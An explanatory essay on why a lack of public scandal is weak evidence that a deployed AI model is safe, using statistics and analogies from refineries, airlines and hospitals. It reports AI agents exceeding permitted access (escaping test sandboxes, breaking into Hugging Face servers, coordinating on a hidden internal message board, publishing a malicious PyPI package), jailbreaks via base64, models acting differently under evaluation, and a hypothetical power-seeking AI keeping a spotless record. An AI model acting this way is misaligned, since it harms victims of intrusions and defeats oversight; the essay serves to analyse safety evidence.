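# Does a lack of public scandal show that a deployed AI model is safe?

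## What a clean public record is, and two ways to explain it

A clean public record is a period of deployment in which no failure of an AI model became a public scandal. Buyers, regulators and journalists often have to judge a model that many people have used for a year without anything embarrassing going viral. They need to know how strong that record is as evidence that the model is safe.

Two explanations fit a clean public record. The safety explanation is that the model seldom behaves harmfully, whether or not the public can see it. The suppression explanation is that the developer removed the visible forms of failure while others remain. A hospital about to buy the model needs to know which is true, but both predict a year without public scandal.

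### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer people. Developers deploy a model when they open it to customers or the public, and the real conversations and tasks it then handles are its production traffic. An AI agent is a model that writes text and also takes actions, such as running code, sending e-mail or changing files, often over many steps and with little supervision.

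After only its first stage of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including abuse and instructions for crimes. Developers therefore add safety training, which rewards wanted answers and penalises unwanted ones. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the better-rated ones. Refusal training, another part of safety training, teaches the model to decline requests the developer judges harmful. Developers and outsiders also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail so that the developer can find and fix the failures.

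An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, whether or not anyone reported it. A model can therefore have a clean public record despite many incidents. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended and is caused by the model itself rather than by an outside fault such as a broken database.

The last idea is Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. If managers judge a hospital by its waiting times, the hospital can shorten them by starting the clock later. The number of scandals roughly tracks how often a model visibly goes wrong, as long as nobody trains the model to avoid scandals. Once developers do, the number can fall while the harm stays the same.

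### One model, four kinds of harm

Both explanations can hold for the same model, because a developer may have fixed one kind of failure and only hidden another. We therefore have to ask which explanation applies to each kind of harm separately, and four kinds differ considerably in how easily the public would find out about them.

Offensive or dangerous text is the easiest failure to notice. A slur or a bomb recipe fits in a screenshot and needs no expert to interpret it, and a journalist can try to reproduce it in minutes.

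Harm to the user mostly happens in private. A chatbot may give bad medical advice or encourage a delusion, and the user may like the answer, as many users liked the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

When an agent does something unauthorised, such as deleting files it was not allowed to touch or falsely reporting that it ran tests, it leaves traces in company logs. The company has little reason to publish those logs.

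Help with large-scale misuse is even harder to detect, because the user wants to keep it secret. Criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI attack tools. Victims of these attacks will rarely learn which model the attacker used.

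A year without public scandal is therefore fair evidence about offensive text but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. How much weaker depends on the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the model produces a harmful failure of a given kind, and the visibility, which is the probability that such a failure becomes publicly known.

Many visible failures do little harm. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins and gremlins, which made the news but probably hurt no one. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality setting and stopped it with a specific instruction.

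### How scandal became a yardstick

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. The company's head of research apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

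In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine and that it loved him. The newspaper ran the exchange on its front page. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) also reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer had just described Tay as a catalysing event, after which the company set out to avoid similar mistakes.

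Google had its own public embarrassment in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and avoid the problems of earlier image generators. This tuning helped cause the embarrassment because it didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model also became so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

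In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a new instruction, which xAI then removed, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed a code update that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reported that a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok and that Poland's digital minister promised a report to the European Commission.

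Buyers don't weigh public scandals consistently. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract within a week of Grok's hateful posts, as Fortune (2025) reported. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, seemed stricter at first. According to a Wired report relayed by FedScoop, two sources believed the agency had dropped a Grok deal over the posts. The agency replied that it applied the same due diligence to every company. By 25 September it had a Grok agreement at $0.42 per organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), so any delay the scandal caused lasted about two months.

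Of these episodes, Sydney is the most relevant here, because a Microsoft executive publicly cited a lack of complaints when users had in fact complained. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found posts from the test in India on Microsoft's own support forum, including one by a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the product was. Parakhin later conceded that the team had missed some cases.

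Ordinary feedback was no help either, because the average rating was high despite a rare, alarming failure. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of the public preview, reported that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI-powered answers were a thumbs up. It attributed the strange replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, which most people would never reach.

Microsoft's remedy shows that suppression can happen without bad faith. The programmer Simon Willison listed the new limits: five messages per conversation, 50 a day, and filters that cut the chat off when users drew Bing into talking about its own opinions or feelings. When users asked about Sydney, the chatbot now replied that it preferred not to continue. These measures were a sensible quick fix that kept users away from the conditions in which Sydney had appeared, but outsiders could not tell from them whether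 the underlying model would behave any better in a long conversation.

### Alexander's argument and its converse

In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the essayist Scott Alexander argued that embarrassing outputs matter even to people who do not care about rude chatbots. OpenAI badly wanted a model that journalists could not trick into racist remarks, and it assigned capable people and used a large amount of RLHF to build one. Users still got around the training, for instance by writing a forbidden request in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits.

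Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a similar result in an earlier experiment, when it trained a story-writing model to avoid violent scenes. It needed about six thousand examples of wrong responses to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still make the model write them. Alexander concluded that a company does not control its model if it cannot prevent the behavior it is trying hardest to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* later made a related point about far stronger systems, and quoted OpenAI's 2023 statement that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI.

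This reasoning is valid. If a developer has control of its model and tries to prevent some output, that output will not appear. OpenAI tried to prevent the output and it appeared anyway, so OpenAI lacked control. But the absence of an output does not show that a developer has control, because several other things could also explain it. The developer may have trained against each known trick, a filter may delete the output before anyone reads it, or people may have lost interest in looking.

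Alexander's essay predicted that OpenAI would probably solve its immediate publicity problem by training its model not to misbehave on the thousands of bad prompts the public had found. Alexander argued that this method fails once a single failure would be a disaster, or once a model behaves well only where someone is watching.

Offensive text was the failure that chatbot developers were working hardest to prevent, so their failure to prevent it suggested that they would do no better on problems they had worked on less. For the same reason, success at preventing it is weak evidence that they have solved those other problems. A company can stop its chatbot from producing offensive text and have barely started to work on what its agents do in a customer's files.

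The safety explanation is still plausible. Some kinds of failure have become rarer. AAP gives the example of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes confidently. A year without scandal does make it more likely that a model is well behaved. How much more likely depends on how probable such a year would be if the model were not well behaved.

### Safety and brand protection

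Some people who worry about severe risks from AI complain that companies let "AI safety" come to mean protecting a brand. *Beware safety-washing*, an online essay, borrows from the idea of greenwashing and defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a company's priority. One method it lists is using "safety" to mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful. The essay warns that safety-washing can create a false sense of security and weaken a company's incentive to do the harder work, since the company already gets credit for it. Other critics object to filters because they leave the model as capable of harmful output as before, while fewer people see what it would have produced.

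The reply is that learning to guarantee that a model never says X helps a developer guarantee that it never says something worse. The same kind of training teaches a model to refuse to write a sex scene and to refuse to explain how to make a plague. Many people also try to break low-stakes rules, so a developer can learn that its guardrails are weak without serious harm being done.

This reply has considerable merit, but it depends on the practice target. Developers learn nothing from banning particular swear words, because a word filter can enforce the ban without any change to the model. The target must be about as hard as good behaviour in general, and success at it must correlate with success elsewhere. It must also receive no more effort than other targets, or it isn't a fair sample of what the developer can achieve. Offensive text in a famous chatbot fails that last condition, because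 it causes scandals and so developers give it extra attention. Work on preventing it may therefore be useful practice, but success may still be weak evidence that developers have prevented the harms that got less attention.

### Why good behaviour is hard to measure

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, describes the difficulty in general terms in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. Engineers crash test cars and drive new models where there is little traffic, so they find most faults before much is at stake. Some AI problems are like this, including toxic language, which Karnofsky says is relatively easy to test for. Karnofsky gives four reasons why other AI problems are not.

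In the worrying version of the suppression explanation, the model itself hides its bad behavior. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem. Suppose a developer changes how it trains a model and then finds fewer cases of deception. The model may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many rivals failed drug tests, and the investigation that exposed him came more than five years after his last win. Suppression doesn't require a deceptive model, since a filter or a cap on chat length can also keep bad behavior from appearing.

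The King Lear problem is that an AI that behaves well under human control might act differently once it could escape that control. Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them the kingdom. Karnofsky compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators can test a car on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to seize control.

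The lab mice problem was that the AI systems of the time were too weak to show the deception researchers wanted to study. This is now partly out of date, because AAP reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each. Researchers therefore have something to study, but their test results are harder to trust. The first contact problem is that systems far beyond human ability may behave in ways that experience with weaker ones prepares no one for.

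In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that in many ways the best strategy for an AI that wanted power would be to "do absolutely nothing" bad. It would be helpful and honest, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Its record would stay spotless for as long as it chose. This is an extreme, hypothetical case, and a buyer who finds a clean record has more ordinary explanations to rule out first. But more good behaviour could not rule this case out, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Karnofsky suggested interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and closer supervision, such as randomised audits that put extra effort into catching deception.

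## Calculating how much a clean record can prove

The chance that a harmful model would still have a clean public record depends on the number of times people have used it (n), the failure rate (p), and the visibility (v). Each conversation or task counts as one use.

### The basic relation

Each use has probability p·v of causing a public failure, because the model must fail and the failure must then become publicly known. The expected number of public failures over n uses is therefore n·p·v.

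The probability that a single use does not end in a public failure is 1 − p·v. If the uses are independent, the probability that none of the n uses ends in one is (1 − p·v)^n. When n is large and p·v is small, this is very close to e^(−n·p·v), where e is about 2.718. If n·p·v is 1, the model has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. If it is 3, the chance is 5 per cent, and if it is 10, about 1 in 22,000.

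The formula contains p and v only as a product. A clean record is therefore evidence about the size of p·v, but not about whether it is small because the model rarely fails or because people rarely find out.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face a version of this problem, since 100 operations without a certain complication don't show that its risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a formula from "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, that limit is about 3 per cent.

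The 3 comes from the relation above. The surgeon would notice the complication, so v is 1, and the chance of a clean run is exp(−n·p). This equals 5 per cent when n·p is about 3. Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true risk were higher than 3/n, n clean operations in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the risk has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how likely different risks were before the first operation.

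If an AI model has had no public failures, the rule limits the rate of public failures, p·v, to at most about 3/n. The failure rate itself, p, is therefore at most about 3/(n·v). Calculating this limit requires a figure for v, and outsiders usually have to guess n as well.

As an invented example, suppose people have used a model one billion times without a public failure. If one failure in 100 becomes public, v is 0.01 and the failure rate is at most 3 in 10 million, which is a useful limit. If only one failure in 100 million becomes public, n·v is 10 and the limit is 0.3, so the same record is consistent with a model that fails almost a third of the time. A rate that high is implausible for giving out bomb recipes, but less so for telling users what they want to hear.

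Two more invented models, each with a billion uses, show how different the harm behind equal records can be.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (p) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Visibility (v) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harmful failures | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected public failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a clean record | 37% | 37% |

Model B does a hundred times as much harm as Model A, but a buyer who looked only at their public records would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

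### Comparing the two explanations

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives how much a clean record should shift the buyer's odds between the safety explanation and the suppression explanation. The buyer multiplies the starting odds of safety to suppression by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean record under the safety explanation divided by its probability under the suppression explanation.

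S is the expected number of public failures if the safety explanation is true, and H is the expected number if failures remain hidden. The probabilities of a clean record under these two explanations are exp(−S) and exp(−H), so the likelihood ratio is exp(H − S), which depends only on the difference between the two expected numbers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe model would cause an average of 0.1 scandals a year, and an unsafe model whose visible failures had been suppressed would cause 0.5. A clean year multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.5, so a buyer who was 50 per cent confident of its safety should become 60 per cent confident. If the suppressed model would have caused five scandals a year, the factor would be about 134 and the buyer could be 99 per cent confident, but a model with that many scandals would hardly count as suppressed. The more thoroughly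 a developer removes an unsafe model's visible failures, the closer its chance of a clean year comes to a safe model's, and the closer the factor comes to 1.

A clean record counts heavily against a third possibility, that the model is bad and nobody has hidden it. Suppose a buyer starts with a 40 per cent probability that the model is safe, 30 per cent that it is bad and this has been suppressed, and 30 per cent that it is openly bad. If an openly bad model would cause an average of ten public scandals a year and either of the others would cause 0.1, a clean year all but eliminates the openly bad model. The probability of safety rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and the probability of suppression rises from 30 to 43. The buyer has good reason to feel better about the model, but the odds of safety against suppression are still four to three.

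*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing those starting odds on everything already known about the risk and carrying the full range of uncertainty forward. It calls this being "candid" rather than "conservative", and warns that using the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious estimate can backfire when people feed it into later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

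Suppose one AI model has a billion clean uses and another, released last month, has 10 million. If failures are equally visible in both, the limit for the new model is a hundred times higher, although nothing suggests that it is worse. A buyer who treated the limits as estimates would choose the older model. But the limit is only the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, and a buyer needs other evidence, such as test results, to judge how far below it the true rate is.

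### Where silence is good evidence

A clean record is most reliable as evidence about failures that many people try to cause and anyone can show to others, such as offensive text from a famous chatbot. Millions of people can try to provoke such text, and those who succeed usually want an audience. Visibility is therefore high, perhaps far above the 1 in 100 in the first invented example.

Hostile users also make the record more informative because they concentrate on the requests most likely to make the model fail, which tests it harder than ordinary use does. Suppose they make 10 million attempts at one kind of offensive output and would publish one success in ten. If no success is published, the success rate per attempt is at most about 3 in a million, and the rate in ordinary conversation is probably much lower. The lack of published successes is evidence that such failures are rare, because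 people looked for them and would have published some of what they found.

The result applies only to the failures people were trying to provoke. It is poor evidence about slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, which nobody can provoke quickly. It also weakens if the public loses interest and stops trying.

### Why the real limit is weaker

The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. The use of an AI model meets neither condition.

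Many uses are near-copies of each other. If a billion uses consist of 10 million people each making the same kind of request a hundred times, the record may count as closer to 10 million trials than a billion, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate by up to a hundredfold. Failures also cluster, because a single changed instruction can alter a model's behaviour in every conversation at once, as happened with Grok in July 2025, and one published failure prompts other people to look for more. When scandals come in bursts, quiet years are more common than the formula predicts for the same average number of scandals, so a quiet year is weaker evidence of safety.

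Some failures also occur only under special conditions. Microsoft attributed the strange replies of its Bing chatbot to unusually long sessions. If one use in a million meets the condition for a failure, a billion uses contain only 1,000 relevant trials. Even if every failure would have become public, the failure rate under that condition could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 despite a clean record. This matters to a hospital or a bank, whose requests may differ greatly from the public's.

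The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and it can differ greatly from one user to another. They knew of no method for using test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

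### Starting again with each version

Developers replace their models every few months, and it is unclear how much the old version's record should count as evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar question about repaired software. A repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so an engineer who wants high confidence in the repaired program has to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Most statistical models of software reliability assumed that repairs work.

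A developer might argue that its new model is safe because it was built the same way as earlier models, which were all safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strongly a record like this supports such a conclusion. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and an observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes that is five in six, leaving a one in six chance that the next product falls short. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the earlier successes were real. The second assumption is particularly hard to justify for AI models, since a clean public record does not establish that the earlier models were safe either.

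Repairs also change which failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. If engineers see every failure, as in a laboratory, the failures that remain are rare. The public sees only some of an AI model's failures, and it first finds those with the highest p·v. A developer that fixes only what the public finds can therefore be left with common failures that are hard to see, as well as rare ones.

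### Failures too rare to test for

For the most severe harms, it would be hard to infer safety from a clean record even if every failure became public. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should conclude after a program has run for some time without failing. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and failures occur at random at a constant rate, the probability that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so under these assumptions a program with one clean year has an even chance of a second.

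Civil aviation required much more than even odds, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. An observer with no prior information would need to see a billion hours without such a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

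Strong prior evidence would shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence would come from that evidence rather than from the clean record. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds of a million clean hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, similarly found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that classical statistical methods required impractically large amounts of testing for life-critical software, and that models extrapolating from past repairs did not remove the need for it.

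Popular AI models have one advantage over flight software because they are used so many times. A billion uses is plenty for measuring a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, provided that somebody notices it, but not for measuring the risk of a catastrophe. If a disaster would be too large for anyone to miss, v is 1, and a billion clean uses limits its probability to 3 in a billion per use. If people then use the model ten billion times the next year, that limit allows 30 disasters.

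More generally, after n uses without a failure, an observer still cannot rule out about three failures in the next n. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a disaster happens less than once a century would take about 300 years without one, with the same model at the same level of use.

### Injuries and explosions at BP

The calculations so far treat one kind of failure at a time. People who trust a clean record often also assume that the failures they can count are a guide to the ones they can't. Industries that have counted accidents for decades have some evidence on whether this is true.

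On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an eleven-member outside panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed staff from the plants to head office, surveyed the workforce and had technical consultants review how each plant controlled its hazards.

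The panel distinguished between personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, and process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had considerably improved its personal injury rates and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel said this mistake had created "a false sense of confidence". It found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, not just Texas City, where the disaster happened.

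According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting executive in July 2004 that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Three workers died there that year, and releases of hazardous material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these releases but did not use the figure to manage the plant. Senior executives considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

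Some people at the refinery knew how bad things were. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months, and that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Liquid in the tower that overflowed had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, and operators had not reported these events. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier incidents involving the vent system through which the liquid escaped. BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

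BP's experience strengthens the case against treating a model's success at avoiding offensive text as a sign of success elsewhere, since a low rate of minor injuries reveals little about the pressure in a pipe. But the analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because the same safety training can affect many kinds of behaviour in a language model, whereas handrails and pressure valves have nothing to do with each other. Tests are needed to find out how far the effects of that training extend.

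The investigators also studied BP because a refinery had exploded. They did not compare refineries with falling injury rates to refineries with rising ones, so we can't learn from their reports how often a good injury record is misleading. The reports do show that a good record can mislead people even when they have better information in their own files.

### Minor incidents and deaths at airlines

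Airlines allow a proper comparison because fatal crashes almost never go unnoticed. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang examined whether passengers were more likely to die on airlines that had more minor mishaps.

Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline's record of them mostly reflects luck, while minor events are common enough to give steadier figures. If chance decides which mishaps turn fatal, an airline with more mishaps should have more deaths in the long run.

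Barnett and Wang studied the major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. For each airline, they calculated the rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures and the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They measured the correlation between these two figures, which would be close to 1 if the airlines with the most mishaps also had the highest death risk, and 0 if there was no linear relationship.

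| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations were negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, slightly lower death risks. Leaving out the trivial events did not improve the measure. In *World Aviation Safety Data*, slides from a 1997 symposium, Barnett (1997) had already pointed out that the measure got worse as the events got more serious. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major US airlines, while the death risk fell to a third of its earlier level.

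The differences in death risk between airlines were consistent with chance, so these figures do not show that mishaps make an airline safer. The country's large established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir had the worst record, with a death risk about five times that of the others, but if all these airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11 per cent chance that one would have so large a share of the losses. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. If the airlines were equally safe, no count of minor events could have predicted which would do worse. Barnett and Wang concluded that the counts are useful for learning how to prevent accidents, but not for measuring an airline's current safety.

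They also showed how easily a clean record can mislead someone who ranks companies by it. A passenger group gave airlines letter grades based on fatal accidents per departure. Under its formula, a small airline with 200,000 departures and no fatal accident would get an A, while an identical airline on which one passenger had died would get an F. Rankings of AI developers by public scandals have the same weakness, since a single screenshot can be the only difference between the best-ranked developer and the worst-ranked.

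AI models may well differ from one another more than US airlines did. The airlines had one regulator, and the real differences between them were probably small. If some AI models are far more harmful than others, even a crude count of minor failures might identify the worst. But Barnett and Wang could check their count of minor events against a nearly complete list of deaths. No such list exists for most harms from AI, so nobody knows whether models with more minor public failures also have more serious ones.

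### Drug errors in hospitals

At BP and the airlines, people used a count of one kind of event to judge another. In hospitals, the error count itself was misleading because it depended on whether staff were willing to admit errors.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists completed a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

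Contrary to Edmondson's expectation, units where staff thought more highly of their manager's coaching had higher rates of detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. A researcher who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey also ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

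Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. A nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson had some direct evidence for this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew of only from staff reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also appeared in the charts.

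A tenfold difference in known errors need not mean a tenfold difference in actual errors, because the number of known errors depends on p·v and the units appear to have differed in v. It is unclear how much they also differed in p. Edmondson stressed that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones, and eight units is a small sample. The study therefore does not show that the open units made fewer mistakes, or that the units with the fewest known errors were the most dangerous.

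Similarly, an AI developer that searches its logs and publishes the incidents it finds may look worse than a competitor that does neither, even if their models fail equally often. This matters much more for agents working inside a company, where the only people who can see a failure may be the ones who would have to report it, than for chatbot text, where users can publish failures themselves.

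## Checking whether failures would have been noticed

Visibility is usually the hardest part of the calculation for an outsider to estimate. One way to start is to trace a failure from when it happens to when a newspaper reports it, and look for the points where it could go unnoticed or unreported.

### From failure to headline

To be noticed, a failure must first leave a trace, such as a log entry, a screenshot or a missing file. Most actions an AI agent takes leave a trace, but bad advice that a user reads, follows and forgets may leave nothing that anyone would think to check.

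Someone then has to look at the trace. AI companies record far more than their staff can read, so they use automated monitors, often other language models, to flag suspicious activity. These monitors can only flag activity where the company has turned them on.

Whoever looks also has to recognise that something went wrong and that an AI model caused it. Thousands of odd posts on a website look like spam, and a break-in by an AI agent can look like a break-in by a person.

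The people who understand what happened then have to tell someone outside. A victim may want to avoid embarrassment, and an employee may fear for their job. A company may sincerely see the event as a research finding rather than news.

Finally, a failure becomes a public scandal only if journalists take an interest in it. ChatGPT's goblins made the news because they were funny and easy to explain. Journalists are less likely to cover a corrupted record in a company database, which is neither funny nor easy to explain.

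Visibility is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If every step has an 80 per cent chance, about a third of failures become public. If people look at only one trace in 100 and the other four steps stay at 80 per cent, the share falls to 0.4 per cent. A buyer who knows that journalists are keen on AI scandals therefore still knows little about visibility without knowing whether anyone reads the logs.

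The user, the victim, the developer or an outside researcher might discover a failure and make it public. Millions of people could notice offensive text from a famous chatbot, but very few could notice a break-in by an agent during a company's private tests.

### The Hugging Face breach

Failures can go unnoticed for months until people search for them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic and several outside researchers to search for similar failures, and they found some that were months old. Searching made these past failures more visible without changing how often they had happened.

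OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the safeguards it uses in released products turned off. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got online and searched Hugging Face for answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They coordinated through one of OpenAI's internal file services, which they had turned into a message board. Redwood Research, which helped investigate, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

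These agents left many traces, and some OpenAI staff noticed them early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the file service. The security team revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the service, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

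In this case people looked and recognised that agents were responsible, but they did not recognise how serious the problem was, and what they knew did not reach the leaders who needed it. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

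Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. For five days, the public knew about the break-in but not about OpenAI's part in it. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the breach might have been attributed to an unknown attacker, and it would not have appeared in the company's public record.

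The outside investigation was also limited. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the investigation's terms. The investigators covered roughly the week of the breach, spent only a few days at OpenAI's offices and did not examine the agents' separate break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. In each incident, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access. A mistake in setting up the exercise, which an outside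 partner had built, left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation.

Anthropic found all three in about a day. They had gone unnoticed because nobody had looked at the evidence, which had been in the company's files since as early as April.

None of the three victim organisations had raised the alarm either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most elaborate incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it, and the model had obtained credentials that let it into a security company's database. Anthropic still had to tell both PyPI and the security company where the package came from.

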